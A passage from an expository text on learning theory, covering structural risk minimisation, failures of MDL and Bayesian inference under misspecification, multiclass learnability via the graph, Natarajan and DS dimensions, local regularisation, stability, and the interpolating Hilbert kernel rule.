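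With p input variables there are mᵖ cells. For uniform inputs and a smooth boundary, the approximation error is of order 1/m and the distribution-free bound on the estimation error is of order √(mᵖ/n). The two are of the same order when m is about n^(1/(p+2)), which gives a total error bound of order n^(−1/(p+2)). Halving this bound takes 16 times as many examples with two variables and 4,096 times as many with ten.

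The theorem allows any slow enough rate of growth, and a poor choice can waste most of the data. In *Automatic Pattern Recognition*, Devroye (1988) uses a separate test sequence to select from a rich class of rules built on the training data. He bounds the loss from this selection with inequalities of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis kind, and uses them to prove consistency for histogram rules, among others. For a finite number of candidates, Hoeffding's inequality is enough. If we build histograms with 100 different grids and compare them on 5,000 fresh examples, then with 95% confidence every estimated risk is within 0.029 of the true one. The risk of the histogram with the fewest errors on the fresh examples is then within 0.058 of the lowest risk among the hundred.

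### Structural risk minimisation

In 1974, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed structural risk minimisation (SRM), which chooses the class without a separate test set. SRM starts from a sequence of classes F₁ ⊂ F₂ ⊂ … with finite VC dimensions d₁, d₂, …, and adds to the empirical risk a penalty for the capacity of the class.

The penalty comes from a union bound over the classes. Give each class Fₖ a positive weight wₖ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. We allow the uniform bound for Fₖ to fail with probability wₖδ, so the probability that any of the bounds fails is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every k and every f in Fₖ satisfy

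|R(f) − Rₙ(f)| ≤ pen(k), where pen(k) = C √((dₖ + ln(1/wₖ) + ln(1/δ))/n)

and C is an absolute constant. SRM returns the function f̂, from a class with index k̂, that minimises Rₙ(f) + pen(k). Only finitely many classes matter for a given sample, because the weights tend to zero and the penalty eventually exceeds 1.

When the bounds hold, every k and every f in Fₖ satisfy

R(f̂) ≤ Rₙ(f̂) + pen(k̂) ≤ Rₙ(f) + pen(k) ≤ R(f) + 2 pen(k).

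The middle step holds because SRM minimises the penalised risk. The learner can calculate the first bound, Rₙ(f̂) + pen(k̂), from the sample. Statisticians call the last bound an oracle inequality. Apart from the term for the weight, it is the guarantee that ERM would have over Fₖ if an oracle had revealed which class to use.

Bayes consistency follows if the union of the classes has zero approximation error under every distribution. With δ = 1/n, the penalty for any fixed k still tends to zero, so the risk of f̂ eventually exceeds the lowest risk in Fₖ by at most an arbitrarily small amount. Since this holds for every k and the lowest risks in the classes approach the Bayes risk, the risk of f̂ does too. The VC dimensions can grow at any rate, because the penalty delays the use of the larger classes.

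For grids on the unit square we can write down a penalty with explicit constants. There are 2 to the power m² classifiers that are constant on the cells of an m × m grid. With weights 1/(m(m + 1)), which add up to 1, and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives

pen(m) = √((m² ln 2 + ln(m(m + 1)) + ln 20)/(2n)).

Most of these classes are not nested, but the argument still holds. In the example with the diagonal, minimising the penalised risk selects about 5 cells per side with 1,000 examples and about 15 with 100,000. The excess risks are about 0.08 and 0.027, compared with 0.043 and 0.007 for the grids of 10 and 100 cells per side. SRM is consistent here but chooses grids that are too coarse, because its penalty has to be large enough for every distribution, including those whose labels are pure noise.

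### Sample sizes that depend on the target

The oracle inequality gives a guarantee that is weaker than PAC learnability but stronger than consistency. A rule learns a class F *non-uniformly* if for every f in F there is a sample size m(ε, δ, f) such that, under every distribution and for all n ≥ m(ε, δ, f), the rule's risk is at most R(f) + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size may depend on f but not on the distribution. For example, SRM over polynomial classifiers needs more examples to compete with a polynomial of degree 50 than with a straight line.

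A class is non-uniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. SRM learns any such union because, for f in Fₖ, the sample only has to be large enough that 2 pen(k) ≤ ε. For the converse, suppose some rule learns F non-uniformly, and let Fₖ contain the functions f for which k examples are enough when ε = δ = 0.1. Every function in F belongs to some Fₖ. If Fₖ shattered a set of 2k inputs, then by the no-free-lunch theorem some function in Fₖ would have zero risk under a distribution for which the rule, after k examples, has risk at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. This contradicts the definition of Fₖ, so Fₖ has VC dimension below 2k.

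ERM cannot replace SRM here. Sterkenburg proves that ERM cannot non-uniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension. For any function f in the class and any sample size n, suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from 2n points that the class shatters, and each label agrees with f with probability 2/3, so that f has risk 1/3. For large n, about 30% of the points occur exactly once in the sample, and about a third of those have the wrong label. Because the class shatters the points, every minimiser reproduces these wrong labels. Each one raises the probability of error at its point from 1/3 to 2/3, so the expected excess risk is at least about 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.03 at every large sample size. Unlike in the examples with noiseless labels, better tie-breaking would not help, because every minimiser makes these mistakes.

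Sterkenburg quotes an objection from *Understanding Machine Learning* that non-uniform learnability does not tell a learner in advance how many examples to collect, because the number depends on the unknown best function. The objection is correct, but after collecting the data the learner can still use the first of the SRM bounds, which depends only on known quantities.

### Why no such sequence contains every function

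On an infinite domain, the class of all functions is not a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. Suppose it were the union of F₁, F₂, …, with VC dimensions d₁, d₂, …. Choose disjoint sets A₁, A₂, … of inputs, with dₖ + 1 inputs in Aₖ. Since Fₖ cannot shatter Aₖ, there is a labelling of Aₖ that no function in Fₖ realises. Let f have this labelling on Aₖ for every k, and output −1 at all other inputs. Then f is not in any Fₖ, which contradicts the assumption that the union contains every function.

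The function f is measurable on [0, 1] because the set where it outputs +1 is countable, so the same proof covers the class of all measurable functions. The proof also covers the class of all functions on the natural numbers. Every ERM rule over that class is Bayes-consistent, but no rule learns the class non-uniformly.

SRM can still reach the Bayes risk, because its classes only need to approximate the Bayes classifier. In the earlier example, where labels alternate on shorter and shorter intervals, a polynomial of degree 9 comes within 0.001 of the Bayes risk if inputs are uniform. But because SRM relies on approximation, the number of examples it needs depends on the distribution. If the first 1,000 intervals are equally likely instead, a polynomial of degree 9 errs on more than 49% of inputs, because it changes sign at most nine times. SRM then needs a far higher degree and far more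 data to learn the same target function.

### A penalty that is too small

Not every reasonable-looking penalty for complexity prevents overfitting. The minimum description length (MDL) principle recommends the hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data. For a countable class of classifiers, choose a prior P, which gives each classifier c a positive weight. A common version of MDL minimises

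log₂(1/P(c)) + log₂ C(n, k),

where k is the number of training errors that c makes and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n. The first term is the number of bits needed to specify the classifier, and the second is roughly the number needed to specify which labels it gets wrong. If the error frequency is r, the second term is close to nH(r), where H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r) is the binary entropy.

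Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, construct a problem on which this rule never approaches the lowest risk in the class, however much data it has. Each input is an infinite string of bits x₀, x₁, x₂, …, and the classifier cⱼ outputs the bit xⱼ. The label is a fair coin toss. With one choice of their parameters, the problem works as follows:

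- The bit x₀ differs from the label with probability 0.2, so c₀ has risk 0.2.
- Each example is "hard" with probability 0.7 and "easy" otherwise.
- On an easy example, all the bits x₁, x₂, … equal the label.
- On a hard example, each of these bits is an independent coin toss.

Every classifier except c₀ therefore has risk 0.35. A sample of 100,000 examples contains about 70,000 hard ones, and a given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability about 2 to the power −70,000. Among the first 2 to the power 70,000 or so bad classifiers, we can expect at least one that fits the whole sample. The prior decreases slowly, so specifying the kth classifier takes only slightly more than log₂ k bits. This bad classifier therefore takes about 70,000 bits to specify, and it makes no errors that need describing. The good classifier takes very few bits to specify, but describing its errors takes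 about 100,000 × H(0.2), or 72,000 bits. MDL therefore selects a bad classifier, and because both description lengths grow in proportion to n, it continues to do so however large the sample becomes.

An SRM rule with the same prior succeeds. We can treat each classifier as a class of its own with weight P(c), and Hoeffding's inequality then leads to the rule that minimises

Rₙ(c) + √((ln(1/P(c)) + ln n)/(2n)).

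Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule converges to the lowest risk in the class under every distribution. In the example, the penalised risk is about 0.49 for the bad classifier that fits the sample and about 0.21 for the good one. The two methods use the same information about the classifiers but combine it with the training error differently.

Bayesian inference fails for a similar reason. To apply Bayes' rule, we have to turn each classifier into a probability distribution over labels. The standard way is to assume that the classifier errs with the same probability θ on every input, and to put a prior on θ as well. Grünwald and Langford asked three Bayesians how they would treat the problem, and all three chose this conversion. Under this conversion, the most probable classifier given the data is again a bad one.

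A full Bayesian prediction averages over all classifiers, which might cancel the errors of the bad ones. The paper rules this out with a modified problem in which 40% of examples are hard. The bit x₀ is also a coin toss on the hard examples, but is always correct on the easy ones. On one in twelve of the easy examples, all the other bits are wrong together. The good classifier still has risk 0.2. For large samples, almost all the weight goes to bad classifiers, and averaging cannot remove an error they share, so the Bayesian prediction's risk stays at 0.25 or more.

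Bayesian inference is usually consistent over a countable set of distributions if the set contains the true one. Here the set is misspecified, meaning that it omits the true distribution, because the true probability that a bad classifier errs depends on whether the example is easy or hard. The class also has infinite VC dimension, and the failure requires both conditions. Even a prior probability close to 1 for the good classifier would not prevent it, since the prior changes the comparison by a fixed number of bits, while the gap between the classifiers grows with n.

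A prior that decreases faster reduces the problem but does not always remove it. If encoding the kth classifier takes 2 log₂ k bits, the same argument still works when the good classifier has risk 0.05 and the others 0.07. Allowing all mixtures of the distributions does not solve the problem either. The paper gives an example with three classifiers, each with risk 1/3, in which the mixture closest to the true distribution predicts no better than a coin toss.

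Grünwald and Langford agree that this exact problem is unlikely to arise in practice, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that any penalty based on description length protects against overfitting.

### Do these guarantees justify a preference for simplicity?

Philosophers have long disputed whether Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler hypotheses, has any justification beyond convenience. In 2025, Sterkenburg used the fundamental theorem to derive a qualified version, in which we should favour classes of low VC dimension as far as prior knowledge allows. This means-ends argument supports simplicity as a way to learn reliably, without assuming that the truth is simple.

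Prior knowledge often does not support any small class, and the advice is then of little use. The 2026 sequel therefore extends the argument to structural risk minimisation (SRM). A learner who wants finite-sample guarantees over a large class, such as all polynomial classifiers, should divide it into simpler classes and accept a worse fit to the sample in exchange for a simpler class.

The main objection is that these guarantees are all relative to the chosen classes. The SRM bounds hold for any sequence of classes that the learner fixes in advance. If we put a single polynomial of degree 1,000 in the first class and the straight lines in the fiftieth, SRM would favour the polynomial, with an equally valid guarantee. Sterkenburg cites a result of this kind by Daniel Herrmann, whose "Anti-Occam algorithm" selects from a small class of functions with long descriptions and learns just as reliably.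 Falco Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared SRM over a simple and a complex class with ERM over their union. Their bounds favour SRM when the data come from the simple class and ERM when the data come from the complex one. The philosopher John Norton concludes more generally that appeals to simplicity stand in for factual assumptions about the problem. If so, the argument for SRM is circular, because it supports preferring simple classes only when the best function is in one.

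Sterkenburg accepts that the guarantees are relative but denies that this makes the argument circular, on the grounds that SRM offers a large gain if the learner's ordering of the classes is good and a small loss if it is not. For example, with 100 nested classes of VC dimensions 1 to 100, equal weights and δ = 0.05, the error term in the bound, apart from a common factor, is √(100 + ln 20) for ERM over the largest class and √(k + ln 100 + ln 20) for SRM when the best function is in the kth class.

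| Class that contains the best function | SRM error term relative to ERM |
|---|---|
| 1st | 29% |
| 25th | 56% |
| 50th | 75% |
| 100th | 102% |

SRM has the better bound for 95 of the 100 classes, and its error term is at most about 2% larger for the rest. A learner who doesn't know whether the best function is in an early class can therefore still have reason to use SRM.

A small loss does not help if the ERM bound was already too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg answers that the learner can usually tell when this is so. If SRM returns a function from an early class, the penalty is small, so the training error is a good indication of the risk, whether high or low. If the function comes from a late class, that suggests the sequence suited the problem badly, and the learner can start again with another. This is reasonable practical advice, but a learner who starts again on the same data has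 chosen the new sequence with knowledge of the sample, so the original guarantee no longer applies. In the extreme case, the learner could define a class containing only one function, chosen because it fits the sample perfectly, and incur almost no penalty.

The luckiness argument is not circular, since it does not require the best function to be in a simple class. But it justifies less than most people mean by Occam's razor. It supports fixing some ordering of classes in advance and penalising the later, larger ones. It gives no reason to put straight lines before polynomials of degree 1,000, and Sterkenburg does not claim that it does.

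The claim that learners must trade fit for simplicity to obtain such guarantees also has a gap. Sterkenburg admits that no theorem excludes other methods, and mentions cross-validation as a possible exception. Devroye's method, which selects a rule using a separate test sequence, is a clearer exception. At any given sample size, it performs nearly as well as the best candidate rule, and the learner never needs to calculate a VC dimension. If a rule fits the training data closely, the method rejects it only when it does worse on fresh examples. The claim that consistency on uncountable domains requires "regularization in accordance with SRM" is also too strong, because the k-nearest-neighbour rule is universally Bayes-consistent without any sequence of classes.

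## Learnable problems on which empirical risk minimisation fails

By the fundamental theorem for binary classification, if any rule can learn a class from a sample size fixed in advance, every ERM rule can too. So when ERM fails, no other rule has such a guarantee, and the natural remedy is to restrict the class. But with infinitely many labels, or with losses other than classification error, ERM can fail on problems that other rules learn easily.

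### Labels that name a set

Daniely and colleagues give an example in which each non-blank label names a set of inputs. For any set A that is finite or has a finite complement, the function f_A outputs the label "A" on every input in A and a blank on every other input. A single non-blank label therefore identifies the whole function.

Suppose every label in the sample is blank. Both f_∅, which always outputs a blank, and f_B, where B is the set of all inputs outside the sample, fit the sample perfectly. If f_∅ generated the labels, its risk is 0. But f_B is wrong on every input in B, so its risk is the missing mass, the probability of drawing an input outside the sample. With a million equally likely inputs and 1,000 examples, this risk is at least 0.999.

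A good ERM rule returns f_∅ if the sample contains only blank labels, and otherwise returns the function that the non-blank label identifies. Suppose f_A generated the labels and A has probability p. The rule makes no errors if the sample contains an input from A. Otherwise, its risk is p. The probability that its risk exceeds ε is therefore at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn), so 60 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, however large the domain is. Daniely and colleagues show that a rule of this kind also works in the agnostic setting.

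If the domain is infinite, no single sample size guarantees that the bad rule has low risk under every distribution. On the natural numbers, its risk still tends to zero under each distribution, because the missing mass tends to zero. On [0, 1] with uniform inputs, its risk is 1 for every n.

If we replaced every set name with +1, the class would shatter every finite set of inputs and no rule could learn it. The set names make the class learnable, but a sample may contain only blanks. Whether ERM succeeds then depends on how it breaks ties among the functions that fit the sample equally well.

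### Graph and Natarajan dimensions

Shattering has two standard extensions to more than two labels. Both require a class to realise every division of a set S of inputs into two parts, but they differ in which labels they allow on the second part.

- The class *G-shatters* S if there is a reference function f such that, for every subset T of S, some function in the class agrees with f everywhere on T and disagrees with it everywhere on the rest of S.
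- The class *N-shatters* S if there are two reference functions, different at every input in S, such that, for every T, some function in the class agrees with the first on T and with the second on the rest.

The graph dimension is the size of the largest set that the class G-shatters, and the Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set that it N-shatters. With two labels, disagreeing with one function means agreeing with its opposite, so both dimensions equal the VC dimension.

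In the example with set names, the class G-shatters every finite set S, with f_∅ as the reference function. For any subset T of S, the function named after S \ T agrees with f_∅ on T, where both output blanks, and differs from it on the rest of S, where it outputs its own name. The graph dimension of the class is therefore infinite if the domain is infinite.

The class has a Natarajan dimension of only 1. To N-shatter two inputs, it would need two different labels at each input and a function for each of the four combinations. At least one of the two labels at the first input is the name of a set. Only one function outputs that name, so the name cannot be paired with both labels at the second input.

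The graph dimension determines whether every ERM rule works. It is the VC dimension of the binary patterns of right and wrong answers produced by comparing each function's output with the correct label. If the graph dimension is finite, uniform convergence follows as in the binary case. Daniely and colleagues also prove a converse for the worst ERM rule, which disagrees with the reference function at every unseen input of a G-shattered set. In the realizable setting, the number of examples this rule needs is proportional to the graph dimension, up to a factor of ln(1/ε).

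A finite Natarajan dimension is necessary for any rule to learn the class, because an N-shattered set contains a copy of a binary problem. With k labels, the two dimensions satisfy

d_N ≤ d_G ≤ 4.67 log₂(k) d_N.

For ten labels, the graph dimension is at most about 15.5 times the Natarajan dimension. The two dimensions are therefore either both finite or both infinite, so every ERM rule learns every learnable class, although some rules may need more data than others. This bound does not apply when there are infinitely many labels. Its logarithmic dependence on the number of labels is unavoidable, since on a domain of m inputs the set-name example uses 2ᵐ labels and has graph dimension m.

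Daniely and colleagues suggest that a good ERM rule should consider few functions for each target. For example, an ERM rule that predicts only labels in the sample has risk at most of order d_N ln(n)/n in the realizable setting, even with infinitely many possible labels, where d_N is the Natarajan dimension and n is the sample size. The learner restricts the rule's choices after seeing the sample and does not change the class. Daniely and colleagues conjectured that every class has an ERM rule whose required sample size depends on d_N in this way, but a later example will show that this is false.

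### A convex problem with a misleading minimiser

ERM also fails in convex optimisation, for a reason other than ties. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the earlier problem, in which the learner picks a point h in an infinite-dimensional ball of radius 1, and remove the squared length that made ERM work. The loss is then the distance between h and x over the selected coordinates, and the task resembles estimating the centre of a distribution from measurements with missing entries.

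If x is always at the origin and a coin toss decides whether each example includes each coordinate, some coordinate j is again missing from every example. The point at distance 1 from the origin along that coordinate has empirical risk 0, but its risk is 1/2, while the origin has risk 0.

This happens at every sample size when there are infinitely many coordinates, but a finite number can cause the same problem for a given sample. With ten examples and 1,024 coordinates, the probability that at least one coordinate is missing from all ten examples is about 0.63.

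So far, a better way of breaking ties would help, because the origin also has empirical risk 0. To rule this out, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss:

0.01 × Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ (hᵢ − 1)².

The loss is now strictly convex, so the minimiser is unique. On a coordinate that no example includes, only the added term matters, and it pulls hⱼ towards 1. If the minimiser were strictly inside the ball, hⱼ would have to equal 1, which is impossible for a point of length below 1. The minimiser therefore has length exactly 1. Its risk is at least

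E √(Σ hᵢ²) ≥ E Σ hᵢ² = ½,

where each sum runs over the coordinates that a random example includes. The inequality holds because the sum is at most 1. The origin has risk 0.01, so the only minimiser has an excess risk of at least 0.49, however large the sample.

### Why regularised and online rules succeed

A regularised rule minimises the empirical risk plus (λ/2)‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is the length of h and λ shrinks as the sample grows. In the example, the first coordinate missing from all n examples is typically around number 2ⁿ. The added term has a weight of about 0.01 × 2⁻ʲ on coordinate j, which for j near 2ⁿ is negligible next to a λ of order 1/√n, so the rule keeps that coordinate close to zero.

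The general proof uses the curvature of the penalty. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, replacing one of the n examples moves the regularised minimiser by at most about 4L/(λn). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive from this a bound on the expected excess risk of roughly

λ/2 + 4L²/(λn).

The first term is the most that the penalty can increase the risk, and the second comes from the minimiser's sensitivity to single examples. For L = 1 and 10,000 examples, setting λ to 0.028 makes the bound about 0.03 for any distribution.

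This resembles structural risk minimisation over balls of increasing radius, but it works for a different reason. Uniform convergence fails even on a tiny ball of radius r, because in the original problem the empirical and expected risks differ by r/2 at the point at distance r along an unseen coordinate. The learner also cannot replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the length of h, because the limit would have to shrink to zero when x is always the origin but grow to 1 when x is always at distance 1 along the first coordinate.

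An online rule also succeeds. It starts at the origin, takes a small step after each example to reduce the loss on that example, and returns the average of the points it visited. In the original problem, a coordinate that no example includes stays at zero. More generally, each point depends only on earlier examples, so the loss on the next example is an unbiased estimate of the point's risk. The analysis therefore doesn't need a bound that holds for every point in the ball at once.

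### Stability

A rule is *stable* if replacing one training example has little effect on its losses. More precisely, let fₙ be the rule's output on a sample and fₙ⁽ⁱ⁾ its output after we replace the ith example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that, for every sample, every choice of replacements and every test example z,

(1/n) Σᵢ |loss(fₙ⁽ⁱ⁾, z) − loss(fₙ, z)| ≤ s(n), where s(n) → 0.

A rule is *asymptotically risk-minimising* if the expected gap between its empirical risk and the lowest empirical risk in the class tends to zero at one rate for all distributions. By their theorem, a problem with a bounded loss is learnable at one rate for all distributions if and only if some rule is both stable and asymptotically risk-minimising.

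The proof that such a rule learns compares fₙ with fₙ⁽ⁱ⁾, the function the rule returns when a fresh example z replaces the ith one. Since fₙ was not trained on z, its expected loss on z is its expected risk. But z is a training example for fₙ⁽ⁱ⁾, so the expected loss of fₙ⁽ⁱ⁾ on z, averaged over i, is the expected empirical risk of fₙ. The difference between these two losses is therefore the expected gap between risk and empirical risk, which stability bounds by s(n). The expected excess risk is then at most s(n) plus the expected amount by which the rule's empirical risk exceeds the minimum.

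This argument concerns only the functions that the rule returns, so bad functions elsewhere in the class don't affect it. In the set-name example, the bad ERM rule is unstable because, if all the labels are blanks, putting a new example into the sample changes the rule's loss on that example from 1 to 0.

The proof of the converse takes any rule that learns the problem and runs it on only √n of the n examples. With 10,000 examples, the new rule uses 100, so replacing any of the other 9,900 has no effect, and the average effect of a replacement is at most 1% of the largest possible change in loss. The new rule is therefore stable, and it still learns, though more slowly.

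It remains to show that the new rule nearly minimises the empirical risk. Suppose we draw a few examples at random from the sample and give them to the original rule. Its guarantee covers every distribution, including the one that makes the n training examples equally likely, so its output has nearly the lowest empirical risk. But a few draws from a large sample rarely repeat, so they are also like a fresh sample from P, and the same output has nearly the lowest risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deduce that the lowest empirical risk is close to the lowest risk in the class. The new rule's risk is close to the lowest risk in the class, and its empirical risk is close to its risk, so its empirical risk is also close to the lowest possible.

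The theorem is more useful for recognising a learning rule than for finding one, because this construction starts from a rule that already learns the problem. For randomised rules, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a single generic algorithm that learns every learnable problem, but they call it highly impractical. The theorem also assumes that the rule returns a member of the class, whereas some multiclass problems can be learned only by improper learners, which may return a predictor outside the class.

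### When every member of the class is wrong

Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014) that no proper learner can learn certain learnable classes. One such class is a variation on the set-name example. Its domain has 2N inputs, and each set A must contain exactly N of them, which excludes the function f_∅.

Choose A at random and draw inputs uniformly from outside A, so that every label is a blank. A proper learner has to return some f_B, and B must contain N inputs. If the sample contains m different inputs, each unseen input belongs to A with probability N/(2N − m). Whatever B the learner chooses, its expected risk is therefore at least

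(N − m)/(2N − m).

If N is ten times the sample size, this is at least 0.47. An improper learner that predicts blanks until it sees the name of a set makes no errors here, and it learns the class with the same 60 examples as before. We can construct a single class on which proper learners fail at every sample size by combining domains of every size and giving each its own blank. A function from a given domain outputs that domain's blank everywhere outside its set.

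The Natarajan dimension of the combined class is still 1, so this disproves the conjecture that every class has a good ERM rule. Restricting the class further would not help if any of its functions might be the correct one. Enlarging it by adding the functions that always output the same blank does help, because an ERM rule that returns one of these functions when the sample contains only blanks can learn the class.

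In *Understanding Aggregations of Proper Learners in Multiclass Classification*, Asilis et al. give an example of a learnable class that no aggregation of finitely many proper learners can learn. A majority vote among finitely many ERM rules therefore also fails to learn this class.

### The DS dimension

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz also proposed a third dimension, now called the DS dimension, which is defined using *pseudo-cubes*. A pseudo-cube on d inputs is a finite, non-empty set of labellings in which, for each labelling and each input, the set contains another labelling that differs only on that input. A class DS-shatters d inputs if its labellings of them include a pseudo-cube, and its DS dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs it DS-shatters.

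For two inputs and the labels 1, 2 and 3, the following six labellings form a pseudo-cube:

(1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1).

Each labelling differs from the next in one position, as does the last from the first, so the six labellings form a hexagon. N-shattering two inputs would require a square, such as (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1), and the hexagon contains none. A class with exactly these six functions has Natarajan dimension 1 and DS dimension 2.

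The no-free-lunch argument also applies to large pseudo-cubes. If we choose a labelling at random from a pseudo-cube on 2n equally likely inputs, a learner who knows every label except the one at an unseen input still has at least two equally likely labels to choose from there. The expected risk after n examples is therefore at least 1/4, as in the binary case.

Nataly Brukhim and colleagues proved the difficult converse in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (2022), establishing that a class is distribution-free learnable if and only if its DS dimension is finite, even with infinitely many labels. They also found a class with Natarajan dimension 1 that is not learnable. The original set-name class has DS dimension 1, because no two functions share a non-blank label.

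Their bound on the sample size grew like d^1.5, where d is the DS dimension, whereas the known lower bound was linear in d. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, closed this gap. In the realizable setting, the best learner needs a number of examples proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε,

as in binary classification with the VC dimension in place of d.

The learner behind this result uses the *one-inclusion graph*. It lists all the labellings that the class realises on the n training inputs and one test input, then groups together labellings that differ only at one given input. Knowing every label but one narrows the true labelling down to one group, so a learner amounts to a choice of one labelling from each group. It makes an error when the true labelling is in the group but it chooses another. The hexagon has six groups of two. If the learner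 always chooses the next labelling round the hexagon, each labelling belongs to two of these groups and is chosen in exactly one of them.

Pabbaraju proves a conjecture by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz which implies that we can always choose so that no labelling loses in more than d groups. Because the test input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 inputs, the expected risk is at most d/(n + 1). A majority vote among such predictors gives the bound with high probability. The result also settles the universal rates for multiclass problems with countably many labels, which are exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow, as in the binary case. A tree based on pseudo-cubes replaces the VCL tree.

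The Natarajan dimension returns in the agnostic setting. Combining Pabbaraju's bound with results from *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) gives a required sample size, up to logarithmic factors, of

d/ε + (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε².

For small ε, the second term is usually larger. In the proof in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026), the DS dimension controls whether the learner's shortlist of labels contains a correct one, and the Natarajan dimension controls how hard it is to choose from the shortlist.

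### Can regularisation learn every learnable class?

One-inclusion graphs can be infinite, and exponentially large even with finitely many labels. Asilis, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problem*, therefore asked whether a simpler method could do for multiclass learning what ERM does for binary classification. Structural risk minimisation cannot, because it returns a member of the class.

*Local regularisation* gives each function f a score ψ(f, x) that depends on the test input x. The rule predicts the label of x using the function with the lowest score at x among those that fit the sample. It can use different functions at different inputs, so the resulting classifier need not belong to the class.

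For the class with sets of exactly N inputs, a suitable score is 0 if f outputs a blank at x and 1 otherwise. The rule then predicts a blank at x whenever some function that fits the sample outputs a blank there. If the sample contains only blanks, the correct function fits it, so the rule is right at every input whose correct label is a blank.

In *Local Regularizers Are Not Transductive Learners*, Jafar, Asilis and Dughmi (2025) constructed a learnable class on which every local regulariser fails in the transductive model. In this model, an adversary fixes n inputs and a function, and the learner has to predict one randomly hidden label from the others. Transductive and PAC learnability are equivalent, but converting a learner from one model to the other can change the form of its rule. It therefore remained open whether every learnable class has a local regulariser that learns it in the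 PAC model.

*Local Regularization Does Not Characterize Multiclass PAC Learnability* (Hou, 2026) settled the question, also in the negative. Each input to Hou's class can be described as the full results of a tournament in which every player meets every other once, with no draws. Each function corresponds to a pair of players and outputs the winner of their match. An improper learner can learn this class easily. If the training examples show two different winners, those two players are the pair, and the learner predicts the winner of their match. If the examples show only one winner, it always predicts that player. For ε = δ = 0.05, 74 examples are enough, however many players there are.

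To make a local regulariser fail, let the correct pair be u and v, and draw tournaments uniformly from those in which v beats u. Every label is then v. Another pair, v and w, fits the sample only if v also beat w in all n tournaments, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. With ten examples and 1,025 players, about one wrong pair fits the sample on average.

In a new tournament, the regulariser has already ranked all the pairs, and the sample can only remove some of them. Suppose v lost to w, and their match ranks ahead of the one between v and u. If the match between v and w is the highest-ranked one left, the rule wrongly predicts w. The rule would avoid every such error only if the ranking put each player's wins ahead of that player's losses.

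This is impossible if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Player b's results require the match bc to rank ahead of ab, player a's require ab to rank ahead of ca, and player c's require ca to rank ahead of bc. In a random tournament, a quarter of all groups of three players form such a cycle. Hou deduces that for every local regulariser, some way of breaking ties has an expected risk of at least 1/(48e), or about 0.0077, under some distribution at every sample size.

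The number of players in Hou's proof increases with n, so the result rules out only a distribution-free guarantee. The set of possible inputs is countable, and a local regulariser is always right on inputs in the training sample. Under any fixed distribution that some function in the class fits perfectly, the regulariser's risk is therefore at most the missing mass (the probability of inputs not in the sample), which tends to zero as n grows.

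Hou's result does not apply if the score can also depend on the training inputs, but not their labels. Asilis and colleagues had already proved that this form of local regularisation learns every learnable multiclass problem with a nearly optimal sample size. In the tournament example, we can score a pair 0 if the same player won their match in every training tournament and in the new one, and 1 otherwise. If every training label is v and v beats u in the new tournament, the correct pair scores 0. Any other surviving pair that scores 0 also has v as the winner, so the rule predicts v.

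Knowing the distribution of inputs can make improper learning unnecessary. *Proper Learnability and the Role of Unlabeled Data* (Asilis, Devic and colleagues, 2025) shows that an optimal proper learner then always exists, based on a randomised form of regularisation. For the class with sets of exactly N inputs, a learner who has seen only blanks can choose, among the f_B that fit the sample, the one whose set B has the lowest probability. If the correct set A has probability p, then B has probability at most p. Since f_B errs only on inputs in A or B, its risk is at most 2p.

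## Rules that fit noisy data perfectly and still predict well

Some learning rules fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, and still predict well on new inputs. When no single input has positive probability, such an interpolating rule minimises the empirical risk over all measurable functions, even though some other minimisers in that class are wrong almost everywhere. One contrived example returns the stored label at each training input and takes a nearest-neighbour vote at every other input. Less contrived rules use a single formula for all inputs, and some resemble methods in practical use.

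### The Hilbert kernel rule

Let inputs be points in d-dimensional space, with labels −1 and +1. The Hilbert kernel rule computes a weighted average of all the training labels,

fₙ(x) = Σᵢ Yᵢ ‖x − Xᵢ‖⁻ᵈ / Σᵢ ‖x − Xᵢ‖⁻ᵈ,

where ‖x − Xᵢ‖ is the distance from x to the ith training input, and predicts the sign of fₙ(x). As x approaches Xᵢ, the weight of Yᵢ grows without limit, so fₙ(x) approaches Yᵢ. With fₙ(Xᵢ) set to Yᵢ, the rule makes no training errors, however noisy the labels are. It has no parameter to tune.

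In 1998 Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Adam Krzyżak proved that fₙ converges in mean absolute error to the regression function, the average label at each input, whenever the labels are bounded and the inputs have a density. This error is an upper bound on the excess risk of the sign of fₙ, so the rule is Bayes-consistent under all these distributions.

A noisy training label has little effect on predictions at other points when n is large, because the exponent equals the dimension. The number of training inputs within a distance r of x grows like rᵈ, while the weight of each falls like r⁻ᵈ, so the inputs between r and 2r have about the same total weight for every r. The number of times the distance doubles between the nearest input and the farthest is proportional to ln n, so any one neighbour's share of the total weight tends to zero as n grows.

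For example, if n inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the kth nearest is about k/(2n) away and has a weight of about 2n/k. The nearest has about 13% of the total weight when n is 1,000, and 7% when n is a million. With an exponent of 2, it would have about 61% at every sample size. With an exponent of 1/2, distant inputs would dominate the average.

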